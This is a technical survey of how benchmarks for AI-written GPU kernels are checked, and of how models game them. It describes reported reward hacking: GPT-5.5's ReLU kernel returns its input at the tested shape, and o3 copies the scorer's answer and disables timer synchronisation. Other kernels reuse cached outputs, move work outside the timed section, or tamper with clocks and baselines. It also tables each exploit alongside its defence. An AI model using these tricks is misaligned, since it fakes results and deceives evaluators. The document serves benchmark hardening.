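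The low bits of a result can show that it was stored in a smaller format. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults in matrix multiplication, points out that this storage discards the low bits of the fp32 total, which then read back as zeros. If an fp32 output has passed through fp16, the last 13 significand bits of every element are zero. In a true fp32 result, this happens by chance in about one element in 8,000. The test inputs must not produce exact answers that need only a few bits, such as small whole numbers, and any later fp32 operation in the kernel can replace the zeros.

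With ordinary inputs, a tester can compare the kernel's output with two fp64 references, one of which first rounds the inputs to the suspected format. In the matrix product with normally distributed inputs, a kernel that rounds to TF32 and adds in fp32 would be about 0.017 from the reference with unrounded inputs and about 0.0001 from the one with rounded inputs. The same comparison can test for a low-precision accumulator, but the rounding reference must then round its running total after each addition and add in the same order as the kernel.

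The fp64 reference is useful even without the second one. For the LayerNorm bug in Liger-Kernel, Shi tuned a fixed tolerance on correct runs. With an fp64 reference, it caught the bug on all 40 test inputs, with no false alarms. With a PyTorch reference in the kernel's own format, a tolerance tuned the same way caught the bug on 35 inputs and rejected the corrected kernel five times. Even with an fp64 reference, the tuned tolerance caught the bug in the loss kernel on only 65 of 200 inputs and rejected the corrected kernel on 82.

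A kernel's speed can also reveal reduced precision. An H100's CUDA cores can do about 67 trillion fp32 operations a second, so multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes them at least 2 milliseconds. A kernel that finishes in half a millisecond has used Tensor Cores or skipped work. But low-precision hardware can produce high-precision results if the kernel splits each number into several parts. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) does this for fp64 matrix multiplication and reports that its output behaves like that of native fp64 arithmetic. A surprisingly short run time or a low-precision instruction in the code is therefore a reason to run the probes, but it doesn't prove that the kernel is faulty.

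### Recovering the order and width of a sum

A tester can work out the order of additions from a kernel's outputs alone. One test uses the inputs M, 1, −M and 1, where M is so large that adding 1 does not change it. Adding from the left gives ((M + 1) − M) + 1 = 1, while adding in pairs gives (M + 1) + (−M + 1) = 0. Moving M and −M to other positions reveals more of the order, because a 1 counts toward the result only if it joins the total after M and −M have cancelled.

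*A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) mentions FPRev, a tool that infers the order of additions from compiled programs. But the study reconstructed by hand the order that NumPy's sum function uses on an Apple M3 Max, and confirmed it by matching the results bit for bit.

Several groups have used specially constructed inputs to measure the arithmetic of matrix hardware:

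- *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) generates test inputs that adapt to different input and output formats. It extends work by Fasi, Higham, Mikaitis and Pranesh, who measured features such as the number of spare bits an accumulator has for carries.
- *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) uses an automatic solver to find inputs on which two possible designs would give different results. It also proves that adding five terms never needs more than three spare bits.
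- *Hawkeye* (2026) constructs a product just above the halfway point between two representable values. Rounding to the nearest value would round it up, but the Tensor Cores returned 0, so they cut off the low bits instead.
- *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) finds the same truncation on the A100, whose accumulator has 24 fractional bits.

Because of this truncation, a correct kernel that uses Tensor Cores may not match an ordinary fp32 sum bit for bit. Shi therefore measures each new GPU before testing kernels on it. The calibration takes less than a minute and includes multiplying matrices of positive numbers, with 256 to 16,384 terms in each sum. On both GPUs tested, these sums were biased towards zero.

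The hardware studies examine small groups of additions inside the matrix units, while a complete kernel may combine thousands of them. To check a generated kernel, it is usually enough to test whether its accumulator keeps what an fp32 accumulator would, and the cancelling pair tests this directly.

### The accumulator test in the August 2026 audit

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* includes a test for dropped fp32 accumulators. The test feeds the kernel fp16 inputs and compares the output with an fp32 reference computed from the same rounded inputs. Of the roughly 2,550 kernels to which the test applied, 352 (13.8%) failed.

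The test allows an error of 0.02. An fp16 accumulator exceeds this only when the sum has at least 2,048 terms, and its error at 2,048 terms is 0.035. Kernels with shorter sums can use one and still pass, so the true share may be higher.

But perhaps few of these kernels are cheating. They replace PyTorch modules that run in fp32, so a kernel that accumulates in its input format would use fp32 for its original task and lose precision only when reused on fp16 data. The 13.8% therefore measures a hidden risk in reuse, not how often kernels secretly lower the precision of the task they were written for. The researchers also concede that failures of this test can be disputed over tolerance.

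Kernels can avoid the hazard by accumulating in high precision, which most specialised matrix hardware can do with little or no loss of speed, according to El arar and colleagues.

### TF32 and the baseline

TF32 can affect the fairness of a speed comparison as well as the correctness of the results. PyTorch leaves it off by default for matrix multiplications, so if a generated kernel uses it, much of the measured speedup may come from the number format.

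In *KernelBench-Verified*, published in July 2026, Zhang and colleagues switched TF32 on in the baseline and added hidden test inputs. The average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models they had tested in May, fell from 1.43 to 0.88. No model beat PyTorch on average. The cause of GPT-5.5's fall differed by level:

| | Original test | One change | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (single operations) | 1.37 | 1.17 (hidden tests) | 0.90 |
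| Level 2 (fused sequences) | 1.67 | 0.88 (TF32 baseline) | 0.85 |

Level 2 consists largely of matrix multiplications and convolutions, which TF32 accelerates. Level 1 has many simpler operations that TF32 does not affect and that offer more shortcuts. A task counts as affected by the TF32 baseline if at least one model's speedup fell by half or more. Of the 250 tasks, the TF32 baseline alone affected 21.2%, the hidden tests alone affected 11.6%, and both affected 2.4%.

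The paper wrongly describes TF32 as having a 19-bit mantissa. The format has 19 bits in total and stores only ten significand bits. If it stored 19, its rounding errors would be 512 times smaller, and hardly anyone would need to ask whether an fp32 task allows it.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the comparison in bf16, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default. GPT-5.5's average speedup on level 2 was 1.63. They conclude that the model can write fast kernels and that the low fp32 scores come from the choice of baseline. However, the bf16 and fp32 averages cover different sets of tasks, because GPT-5.5 solved 84.5% of level 2 in bf16 and 99% in fp32.

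The TF32 baseline is fair to a kernel that uses TF32, but it penalises one that keeps to the fp32 arithmetic the task appears to require. This may have happened in one of the paper's examples, a matrix multiplication followed by four quick steps. The paper reports that PyTorch takes about 0.95 milliseconds, including 0.15 for the quick steps. GPT-5.5's kernel had a speedup of 0.21, so it must have taken about 4.5 milliseconds. The paper attributes the low score to the small savings from fusing the quick steps. Small savings can't explain a fivefold slowdown, but running the matrix multiplication in full fp32 could. If other kernels also used full fp32, part of the fall from 1.43 to 0.88 comes from comparing full-precision kernels with a reduced-precision baseline.

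Timing each kernel against a baseline of the same precision would be fairer. *KernelOPT* says such baselines are needed to explain its own speedup of 2.89×. It also lists 17 matrix-product tasks in which its kernels round their inputs, permit TF32 or leave the precision unspecified.

### When reduced precision is acceptable

Reduced precision is a legitimate optimisation if the kernel's developer declares it, the baseline uses the same precision and somebody checks that the application can tolerate the error. Shi's "precision plan" is a good way to declare it. The plan lists the format of every stored result and every accumulator, but doesn't fix the order of additions. If a kernel splits a long sum and stores the partial totals in fp16, its plan has to list that rounding too.

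A developer who wants a model to behave exactly as before may reasonably prefer a kernel that matches the reference over a more accurate one. Liger-Kernel's developers changed a kernel for GEGLU, an activation function, so that it rounds an intermediate result where the Hugging Face version does. According to Shi, the old kernel was more accurate.

Lin and colleagues allow lower precision inside a kernel if its input and output data types match and the result meets a tight tolerance. This rule is practical for a benchmark, but it depends on test inputs that make the error visible. A company deploying a kernel can also consider how the result is used. El arar and colleagues show that the precision a sum needs depends on both its condition number and the activation function that follows it. For example, if the sum is about 5 and the next step is tanh, a 1% error in the sum changes the output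 by only about 0.001%.

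## Kernels that work only on the test inputs

A kernel can compute in full precision and still be right only for the values the checker uses. Some operations become trivial on a narrow range of inputs. ReLU, for example, leaves every positive number unchanged. KernelBench's prompt includes the function that generates the test inputs, so a model can use their range to write a kernel that handles only the trivial case.

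### The ReLU shortcut

KernelBench's ReLU task uses a tensor of 4,096 × 393,216 numbers, all between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues published GPT-5.5's kernel for it in July 2026. The kernel works in two steps:

1. It checks whether the input has exactly 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns. If so, it returns the input tensor without reading any of it.
2. For any other shape, it runs an ordinary ReLU kernel, which is correct.

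This kernel scored a 374x speedup on the standard test, the highest in the benchmark. That result raises the average over 100 tasks by about 6% compared with a kernel that only matches PyTorch's speed.

The 374-fold speedup is physically impossible for a kernel that actually computes ReLU. Reading and writing every element moves about 12.9 gigabytes, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200 GPU used in the tests. PyTorch takes about 7 milliseconds on the slower H100, so a kernel that much faster would finish in about 0.02 milliseconds. Checking the result against hardware limits would have flagged it without any new inputs.

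Negating the input values exposes the shortcut. The shape stays the same, so the kernel still returns its input, giving −0.7 where the right answer is 0. Testing other shapes doesn't expose it, because the kernel runs the correct code in step 2 for all of them.

At the tested shape, the ReLU kernel lets negative numbers through, although it includes correct code for other shapes. Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate reward hacking and argue that the model included the correct code so that the kernel would pass tests at those shapes. We can't confirm that from the code alone. The model could see that the inputs would lie between 0 and 1, so it may have treated that range as part of the task and kept the general code for other users.

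### The four hidden distributions

Zhang and colleagues test each kernel on four versions of the standard inputs, and a kernel has to pass all four.

| Change to the inputs | Range | Faults it should expose | ReLU shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | basic errors | passes |
| Multiply by 3 | 0 to 3 | overflow, growing rounding error | passes |
| Multiply by 0.01 | 0 to 0.01 | underflow, division by tiny numbers | passes |
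| Multiply by −1 | −1 to 0 | code that assumes positive inputs | fails |

For 35 of the 250 tasks (14%), at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the standard test and failed a hidden one. The 14% includes the 2.4% of tasks that the TF32 baseline also affected. Of the 35 tasks, 26 are single operations from level 1. Among the hidden tests, negation caught the most failures. The share of kernels that failed could be much lower than 14%, because a single failing kernel is enough for a task to count.

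Some of the failures are ordinary bugs. In one level 2 task, GPT-5.5's kernel computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. If the numbers vary little compared with their mean, this subtracts two nearly equal values and leaves mostly rounding error. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs, 0.236 on inputs multiplied by 3, and 0.089 on inputs multiplied by 0.01.

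Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could anticipate four fixed transformations. This would be easy for ReLU because all the numbers in each version have the same sign. A kernel could read one element, return the input if that element is positive, and return zeros otherwise. It would pass all four tests and still have an enormous speedup, because the harness measures speed only on the unchanged inputs. Mixing positive and negative numbers in one tensor would prevent this. The optional rand_mix function from Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab can do so, since one of its distributions runs from −1 to 1. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues choose among their ten families of inputs separately for each operation.

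Keeping the random seed secret protects against programs that reuse a stored answer, though it would not expose the ReLU shortcut. Budanaz and colleagues describe a program written by the model Qwen3.8-27B that returned its stored result whenever the input's memory address and a few sampled elements matched. Its speedup was 5,309x when the harness reused the same input and 20x when the inputs were new. Their benchmark therefore draws the inputs for the final grade from a seed that the model's own scoring tool never uses.

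### Tasks with a constant answer

Hidden inputs can't help with tasks like the mean of a softmax, where the correct answer is the same for every input, because there is no error to find. KernelBench's version 0.1 repaired several such tasks, including one that applied softmax after an average had left a single value, which always gives 1. Zhang and colleagues found three more in level 2, all with an answer of zero:

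- Task 80 multiplies two matrices and keeps only the largest number in each row. It then subtracts the row's mean, which is now that same number, and applies GELU. GELU(0) is 0.
- Task 83 computes min(x, 0), which leaves no positive numbers, and then limits the result to between 0 and 1. Only 0 satisfies both conditions.
- Task 23 applies group normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each group of channels, and then averages everything.

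GPT-5.5's kernels returned zeros for all three tasks, with speedups of 34, 235 and 71. Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks, which would have raised the model's average speedup on level 2 from 0.85 to about 0.98.

Zhang and colleagues state that all three answers are zero whatever the network's weights. This seems to be wrong for task 23, because PyTorch's group normalisation normally also multiplies each channel by a learnable scale and adds a learnable shift. The scale starts at 1 and the shift at 0, so the average is zero in the benchmark. After training it generally would not be, and a kernel that returns zeros would then be incorrect.

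To look for other constant tasks, the researchers ran every reference with three random seeds on each of the four distributions. They flagged a task only if its output never changed between seeds, which misses tasks whose answers barely vary. In the hinge loss task, for example, the correct answer on standard inputs is typically within about 0.003 of 1. A kernel that always returned 1 would therefore pass under KernelBench's original tolerance, which allows an error of 0.02 in this case. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) uses a broader filter, which removes any task whose output varies by less than 0.01 across random inputs.

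Researchers disagree about tasks that algebra makes much easier without making them constant. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, dropped the three constant tasks and eight of this kind. In one of the eight, a matrix multiplication comes just before a sum over each output row:

Σ_j Σ_k x_k · W_jk = Σ_k x_k · (Σ_j W_jk)

The right-hand side adds up the weights first, so it replaces the matrix multiplication with a matrix-vector product, which needs much less computation. Both groups consider the simplified kernel correct, but they disagree about whether to keep these tasks. Tam and colleagues removed them because the score depends mainly on finding the simplification, while Zhang and colleagues keep them because the answer still depends on the input.

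### Withholding the inputs from the prompt

Some questionable kernels pass all four hidden distributions. Two language models audited fast kernels, and after a manual review, Zhang and colleagues identified four kernels that they consider genuine hacks.

| Task and model | What the kernel did | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss, Kimi K2.6 | matched the targets to rows instead of columns | on most inputs, but hardly at all on random ones |
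| Cumulative product, GPT-5.5 | stopped once the running product was 0 | if a NaN or infinity comes later in the row |
| NetVLAD (combines image features), Gemini 3 Flash | divided by √32 instead of computing the vector's length | if one of 32 clusters is empty |
| LSTM (a recurrent network), Claude Sonnet 4.6 | started from zeros instead of random numbers | if the starting state still matters at the end |

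For these four tasks, the researchers removed the input generator, the exact dimensions and the other test settings from the prompt. The prompt then contained only the reference code and comments describing each tensor's general form, such as (batch_size, sequence_length, input_size). None of the new kernels contained the old shortcut.

However, probably not all four kernels were exploiting the test inputs. The cumulative product kernel stops only when the running product is exactly 0, and 0 times any finite number is 0, so it is correct for all finite inputs, including the long rows of numbers above 1 on which Zhang and colleagues argue it would fail. When the inputs are multiplied by 3, the product grows by about 10% per element on average and overflows after about 900 elements, rather than shrinking to 0 as they write. The overflow is probably why they had to drop that test for this task.

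The other three kernels also have innocent explanations. The hinge loss task generates one target per row, so matching targets to rows is a natural reading, and the mistake caused no error because the matrix was square. In NetVLAD, each of the 32 clusters has already been scaled to length 1, so the combined length is √32 unless a cluster is empty. One empty cluster would make the outputs 1.6% too small, an error of about 0.0001, which is still within the tolerance of 0.001. PyTorch's own LSTM starts from zeros by default.

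The experiment is also weak evidence that withholding the inputs works. It covers only four tasks, and the researchers do not report a comparison in which the models retried with the full prompt. A second attempt alone would often remove an accidental mistake.

The method should still prevent the ReLU shortcut, since a model needs the exact shape and the range of values to write it. But it also hides the dimensions, which Zhang and colleagues consider essential for fast kernels. A prompt could instead give the shapes and leave out how the benchmark generates the values.

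### Kernels tuned to the measured conditions

A model can also fit a kernel to the sizes and settings that a benchmark measures. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied how often this happens when a model improves a kernel over several rounds. The study used 22 tasks for Apple GPUs, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. The cryptography kernels had to match the reference exactly.

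Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each started from a working kernel. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model received the latest results and proposed a new version, which the harness kept if it was correct and scored better on the measured conditions, usually three per task. After the last round, the harness tested the final kernel on one condition not used in the search, such as a new size or differently distributed data. No prompt encouraged the models to game the test.

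The 65 completed runs produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the starting kernel. For 16 of them (30%), the gain did not carry over to the new condition:

- Nine were correct but tuned to the measured conditions. In one cryptography task, Opus wrote a fast path for polynomials of degree 2, the only degree measured. The kernel's speedup was 8.14 at degree 2, but at degree 3 it was 10% slower than the starting kernel.
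- Three relied on a method that suited only the measured data or sizes.
- Two had no room to improve because the starting kernel was already close to the hardware's limit.
- Two returned wrong results.

The rate of incorrect kernels is therefore 2 of 53, or about 4%. One of the two, a kernel by Gemini, had a speedup of 36.5. The search never ran the kernel's separate code for a second number system, where a constant of about nine billion was off by 5. The other, a simulation kernel by Opus, had versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. It used the 32-dimension version for any other number of dimensions, so it failed at 24.

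The study was small, with one type of chip and one run per combination of task and model. Even if the runs were independent, the 30% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 44%. When Gallego repeated three of Opus's runs, one gain disappeared and another recurred with the same weakness in different code. Comparisons between the models are even less certain. *Metal-Sci* (2026), which covered only the ten scientific tasks, had found that Opus's kernels lost correctness under new conditions while Gemini's stayed robust, but the one incorrect kernel in the cryptography tasks was Gemini's.

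### Conditions that nobody can list in advance

Three of the cryptography task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out condition. Four of the resulting kernels had a special branch for it and passed, so the 30% figure excludes them. Gallego reran the three tasks with and without the revealing text. The new runs produced four special branches with the text and none without it. In one task, GPT-5.5's speedup on the held-out condition fell from 2.31 with the text to 0.68 without it.

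Gallego presents this drop as evidence that the leak had hidden a failure to generalise, but the other two models did better on the same task without the leak. Gemini's speedup rose from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus went from a wrong answer to a speedup of 2.29. With only one run per case, all of these changes could be due to chance.

Keeping a test condition secret doesn't help if the model can guess it. The moduli in standard lattice cryptography come from a short public list, so a kernel can have a branch for each one. Gallego proposes choosing held-out conditions from a range too large to list, such as 100,000 possible sizes that are not powers of two. A kernel with branches for ten of those sizes would have a one in 10,000 chance of including the one tested.

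Gallego also proves a general limit. Suppose a kernel has special branches for L exact values, no value has a probability above μ, and the benchmark measures N randomly drawn conditions. The measured score then exceeds the true average by at most

2 · σ · L · √(μ/N)

in expectation, where σ is the most that a branch can change the score. With 128 branches, 2,048 measured conditions and 100,000 equally likely sizes, the limit is 0.018σ.

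The proof covers only branches that name exact values. A kernel can still treat a range of sizes differently or rely on how the data is distributed. In one task that adds points into buckets, Gemini's kernel had a speedup of 6.87 when the points were spread evenly, but 1.02 when one bucket received about 38% of them. Held-out tests therefore need to vary the data as well as the parameters.

Gallego also recommends measuring speed on the held-out condition. At an unexpected size, the ReLU shortcut would run its correct code and pass the correctness check, but it would lose its 374x speedup. However, a legitimate kernel built for one shape can also lose its speed advantage at another, so this test can't distinguish the two when a benchmark permits shape specialisation.

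### Where legitimate specialisation ends

Both language models in the audit also flagged two kernels that Zhang and colleagues cleared on review. One is GPT-5.5's kernel with a loop fixed at 64 channels. The other, also by GPT-5.5, is a vision transformer kernel that adds up 128 terms in each dot product because the task sets the vector length to 128. The reference code's default length is 512, at which the kernel would silently leave out 384 terms.

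The researchers accept both kernels because they are correct for the task's stated dimensions and fixed loop bounds are standard practice. The ReLU shortcut, by contrast, is wrong even for the shape it was written for. Tam and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their rules let a kernel specialise for the declared shapes, data types, constructor arguments and GPU, but not for particular input values, weights, memory addresses, call counts or random seeds. Algebraic simplifications must hold for every valid input and weight, so returning zeros would be acceptable in task 80 but not in task 23.

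Whether a fixed dimension is legitimate also depends on the task. Gallego's tasks required kernels to work with parameters supplied at run time, so Opus's simulation kernel was wrong at 24 dimensions, even though its fault resembles the transformer kernel's fixed limit of 128. Unlike the two cleared kernels, the ReLU shortcut at least switches to general code at other shapes.

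## Kernels that exploit the test program or the timer

The ReLU shortcut fails as soon as the inputs change sign. Other programs pass on any inputs because they interfere with the measurement. A program can score well by copying the answer, altering the comparison, making its own time look short or slowing the reference down. Tighter tolerances and more varied inputs do little to prevent any of these.

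Lin and colleagues ran a kernel-writing agent on SOL-ExecBench, NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 tasks, and their checks flagged 589 submissions (14.5%). Of these, 259 lowered the precision. The other 330, about 8% of all submissions, manipulated the harness or its timing. This count excludes exploits that the checks missed.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, presented its AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025. The system used several language models to translate PyTorch code into CUDA kernels, then repeatedly generated variants and built on the fastest correct ones. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 on those tasks and 1.34 on all 250.

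Sakana AI publicized much larger speedups, claiming that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). It also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

Users on X began testing the kernels almost immediately. One re-timed a kernel listed as about 150 times faster than PyTorch and found it about three times slower. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, also quotes Lucas Beyer of OpenAI, who found a subtle bug in the code. Beyer added that Sakana should have been suspicious because its own two benchmark runs had given wildly different results.

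The harness had accepted kernels whose output memory still held the reference's answer, and METR suspected the same of the result it discarded. The leftover answer can also come from an intermediate step, because a reference with several steps frees its intermediate results along the way, and sometimes one of them equals the final answer. For example, one KernelBench task multiplies two lower-triangular matrices and then sets everything above the diagonal to zero. Those entries are already zero, so the freed product is a copy of the answer. If a kernel's output is allocated in that block of memory, the kernel can pass without writing anything.

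A kernel that passes in the usual run order but fails when the order is swapped was almost certainly relying on leftover data. The test needs a new input or a fresh process, because memory may also hold the answer from an earlier trial.

Sakana already knew about this kind of exploit. Before the correction, Halfacree reported that the company had thrown out some early results because the system had reused the output of a PyTorch run. Its safeguards evidently didn't catch every case.

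Sakana posted a correction on 22 February, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces. The company thanked the user main_horse and other readers, and explained that a memory exploit in the evaluation code had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system had also found exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologized and promised to revise the paper. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarizes a Nikkei Asia report, quotes Ha as expecting the real gains to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level". Those gains are speedups of 1.1 to 2 times, roughly what the paper's medians had already shown.

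In September 2025, Sakana published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which introduces a rebuilt benchmark called robust-kbench. The benchmark tests each kernel with several input configurations and initial weights, covers the backward pass used in training, and measures running time in more than one way. On robust-kbench, a new version of the system reached speedups of up to 2.5x on forward passes.

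The researchers also ran the new system on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels. Its average speedup was 3.13, but only 1.49 after they excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some of the false speedups were between 50 and 120. Four false speedups of 80 would raise the average over 200 tasks by 1.6, about the size of the whole drop, but would hardly change the median.

### Types of exploit and their defences

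| Exploit | How it scores | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Stale output memory | the output block still holds the right answer | fill free memory with NaNs before each run |
| Copied answer | the program finds the reference's output and returns it | keep the reference in a separate process |
| No computation | the program is correct when checked and does nothing when timed | check the output of every timed run |
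| Cached results | the program stores an answer and returns it again | new input values for every timed run |
| Work hidden from the timer | the work runs where the timer does not look | wait for all GPU work and measure total elapsed time |
| Deferred evaluation | the work starts only when the checker reads the output | accept only ordinary tensors |
| Altered clock or baseline | the program changes the measurement itself | take the time outside the program's process |
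| Quiet library call | PyTorch or a vendor's library does the work | record which kernels ran |

The categories apply to other hardware too. *CANN Bench* describes most of them for Huawei's Ascend chips.

### Leftover and copied answers

A kernel that does only part of the work can also pass because of values left in memory. If it skips some elements, the memory may already hold the correct values for them, so Tam and colleagues isolate the reference's output. Filling the memory with NaNs catches both cases. Swapping the order does too, if the memory contains no other copy of the answer.

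Wafer's fused kernel, with its speedup of 104.89 in January 2026, probably also passed because of leftover memory. Wafer already had defensive checks, taken largely from the CUDA-L2 project. These ran each kernel several times to look for hidden work but compared only the running times and discarded the outputs. The suspicious kernel passed again when staff re-tested it by hand with these checks. Comparing the outputs as well was enough to catch it, and the kernel did not run at all on a newer version of AMD's software. This is a vendor's account of its own failure, but Wafer published the kernel's main code and the numbers, so readers can check much of it.

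Wafer's kernel was most likely an ordinary bug, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case where the intent was explicit. OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast Triton kernel that computes running totals. Its program searched the active Python functions for the answer that the scoring code had already computed and returned it. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the GPU. The model's comments in the code described all of this. In another run, o3 returned an object that made every comparison with the right answer come out equal.

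Filling memory with NaNs would not have stopped o3's program, because the answer it returned was a live tensor in the same process. The harness can keep the right answer out of the kernel's process by running the reference and comparing the outputs in a separate process.

### Work outside the timed interval

A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. The CPU adds a kernel to a stream and continues without waiting for it to finish. To time a kernel, the harness usually places one marker in the stream before the kernel and another after it, then reads the time between them. If the program puts its real work in a different stream, the GPU can reach both markers while that work is still running. Lin and colleagues found this in 100 submissions. The harness can prevent it by waiting until every stream on the GPU is empty before stopping the clock.

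Some of these cases may be accidents. Lin and colleagues describe one involving a CUDA graph, which is a recording of GPU operations that a program can replay with little overhead. PyTorch records on a separate stream, but one program did not pass that stream to its kernel. As a result, the kernel ran once during the recording and filled the output with correct results, but the recording was empty. Every timed replay then did nothing and left the correct output in place. A programmer could easily make this mistake. Filling the output with NaNs before each replay and checking it afterwards would reveal the error.

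With deferred evaluation, a program returns an object that looks like a tensor but computes its values only when the checker compares them, after the clock has stopped. Waiting for the GPU before stopping the clock doesn't prevent this, because the program hasn't given the GPU any work yet. Lin and colleagues therefore accept only plain PyTorch tensors, not subclasses. They also count the program's threads, since a background thread can continue the work after the main one has returned.

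A model can also move work to before the timer starts. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes a task in which the model had to speed up language model training. The model found a function that the harness called outside the timed section, moved all the relevant computation there and left only a lookup in the timed section. Anthropic excluded such runs from the final scores, and people checked every top-scoring run. A harness can prevent this exploit by supplying new input values after set-up, so that there is nothing useful to compute in advance.

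Submissions can also tamper with the clock. Lin and colleagues found 134 that replaced timing functions with their own versions. Their harness records the memory addresses of the critical functions and checks them again after the run. Timing from a separate process is safer because the kernel's code can't reach the clock.

Speedup is the reference model's time divided by the program's time, so a program can raise its speedup by slowing the reference. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that found the reference model in memory and made it do extra work before each timed call. The harness reported a speedup of 93,862. Running the program and the reference in separate processes prevents this, as does using a baseline time that the harness measured beforehand.

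Timing noise can also improve a score. After finishing an optimization task, Claude Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code in search of a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58. The gain is only 1.4%, but it could decide a close ranking. A harness can avoid the problem by timing the final program itself and reporting the median.

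*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) avoids many of these exploits by putting the kernel into a complete language model. A separate process measures how long the model takes to produce its first token and each later one. Work on a hidden stream either lengthens these times or finishes too late and makes the output wrong. However, this test is less sensitive, because doubling the speed of a kernel that accounts for 5% of the running time shortens the total by only 2.5%.

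### Repairs to one timing loop

A harness that checks a kernel first and times it afterwards gives the program a chance to behave differently in the two phases. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a sequence of attacks and repairs in which one language model attacked a harness and another fixed it:

1. The attacker returned correct results during the correctness check and cheap zeros during timing. The fixer made the harness check the output of every timed run.
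2. The attacker computed the right answer once, stored it and returned the copy in each timed run. All the runs used the same input, so every output passed. A few tiny GPU operations satisfied a check that the program had launched some kernels. The fixer then supplied a new input for every warm-up and timed run, with the same sequence of inputs for the reference.
3. Three further attacks failed and the process stopped.

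The repair in step 2 takes time and memory. Each set of inputs took up about 8 GiB, so the harness had to create and release the sets one at a time.

In a separate test, Claude Opus still exploited the timer with a program that did the computation on the CPU and gave the GPU only trivial operations. The kernel looked fast because the harness used a profiler that counts only GPU time. Measuring the total elapsed time, as *RealisticTritonBench* does, would prevent this exploit.

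### A hardened harness: SOL-ExecBench

SOL-ExecBench, released in March 2026, combines many of these defences. It tests a submission as follows:

1. The harness runs the reference separately and passes its outputs and running times to the process that will test the submission.
2. It compiles and runs the submission in its own process, with a limit of 300 seconds, so that one submission can't affect the next.
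3. It compares the outputs on several random inputs. It rejects unexpected NaNs and infinities, and all-zero outputs when the right answer is not zero.
4. It locks the GPU's clock speed, at 1,500 MHz for NVIDIA's B200, and runs only one benchmark at a time on each GPU.
5. Before every timed run, it copies the inputs to new memory addresses and overwrites a 256 MB buffer to clear the L2 cache, the GPU's largest on-chip cache.
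6. It does 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs, repeats this three times and takes the mean.

Locking the clock speed and clearing the cache mainly make the timing fair. A GPU changes its clock speed with temperature and power use, so the same kernel can run faster on a cool chip. Data left in the cache from the previous run can also make a kernel look faster than it would be in a real program, where other kernels run between its calls.

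The new addresses in step 5 defeat programs that recognise an input by its location. Lin and colleagues found 67 submissions that reused stored outputs. However, a copied input has the same values as the original, so a program could still recognise it from a few elements and return a stored answer, like the Qwen program that Budanaz and colleagues describe. Lin and colleagues rely on a language model that reads the source code to catch this case. Using new values for every timed run would be a stronger defence.

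The paper also describes no check on the outputs of timed runs, which would be needed to catch a program that produces correct results only during the correctness trials. The reference's outputs end up in the submission's process, where a program like o3's could look for them.

The defences also restrict legitimate kernels. Lin and colleagues ban multiple streams, which a kernel can use to overlap independent work. They consider the ban acceptable because large language-model kernels gain little from such overlap. *CANN Bench* also restricts multi-stream submissions until its tools can observe all streams reliably.

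### The least possible running time

A harness can detect many false speedups without knowing how the program achieved them. Every kernel has to read its inputs from memory, write its output and do the arithmetic in between. The hardware's peak rates therefore set a minimum time:

T_min = max(operations / peak compute rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

The byte count includes each input and each final output once. Intermediate results don't count, because a fused kernel can keep them on the chip.

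Wafer's kernel is a good example. It multiplied a 128 × 16,384 input by a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix of weights. The calculation for memory has three steps:

- The weights are fp32, at four bytes each, so they take up 16,384 × 16,384 × 4 bytes, or 1.07 GB. The input and the output together add less than 0.02 GB.
- The B200 has a memory bandwidth of 8 TB per second, which is more than the AMD GPU that Wafer used. Even at that rate, moving 1.09 GB takes 0.14 milliseconds.
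- The kernel's measured time was 0.020 milliseconds, about a seventh of the minimum.

The arithmetic gives a higher minimum time in this case, about 0.4 milliseconds at the AMD GPU's fp32 peak. The memory limit is more reliable, though, because a kernel can compute faster by switching to a lower precision but still has to read all the weights, which arrive in fp32.

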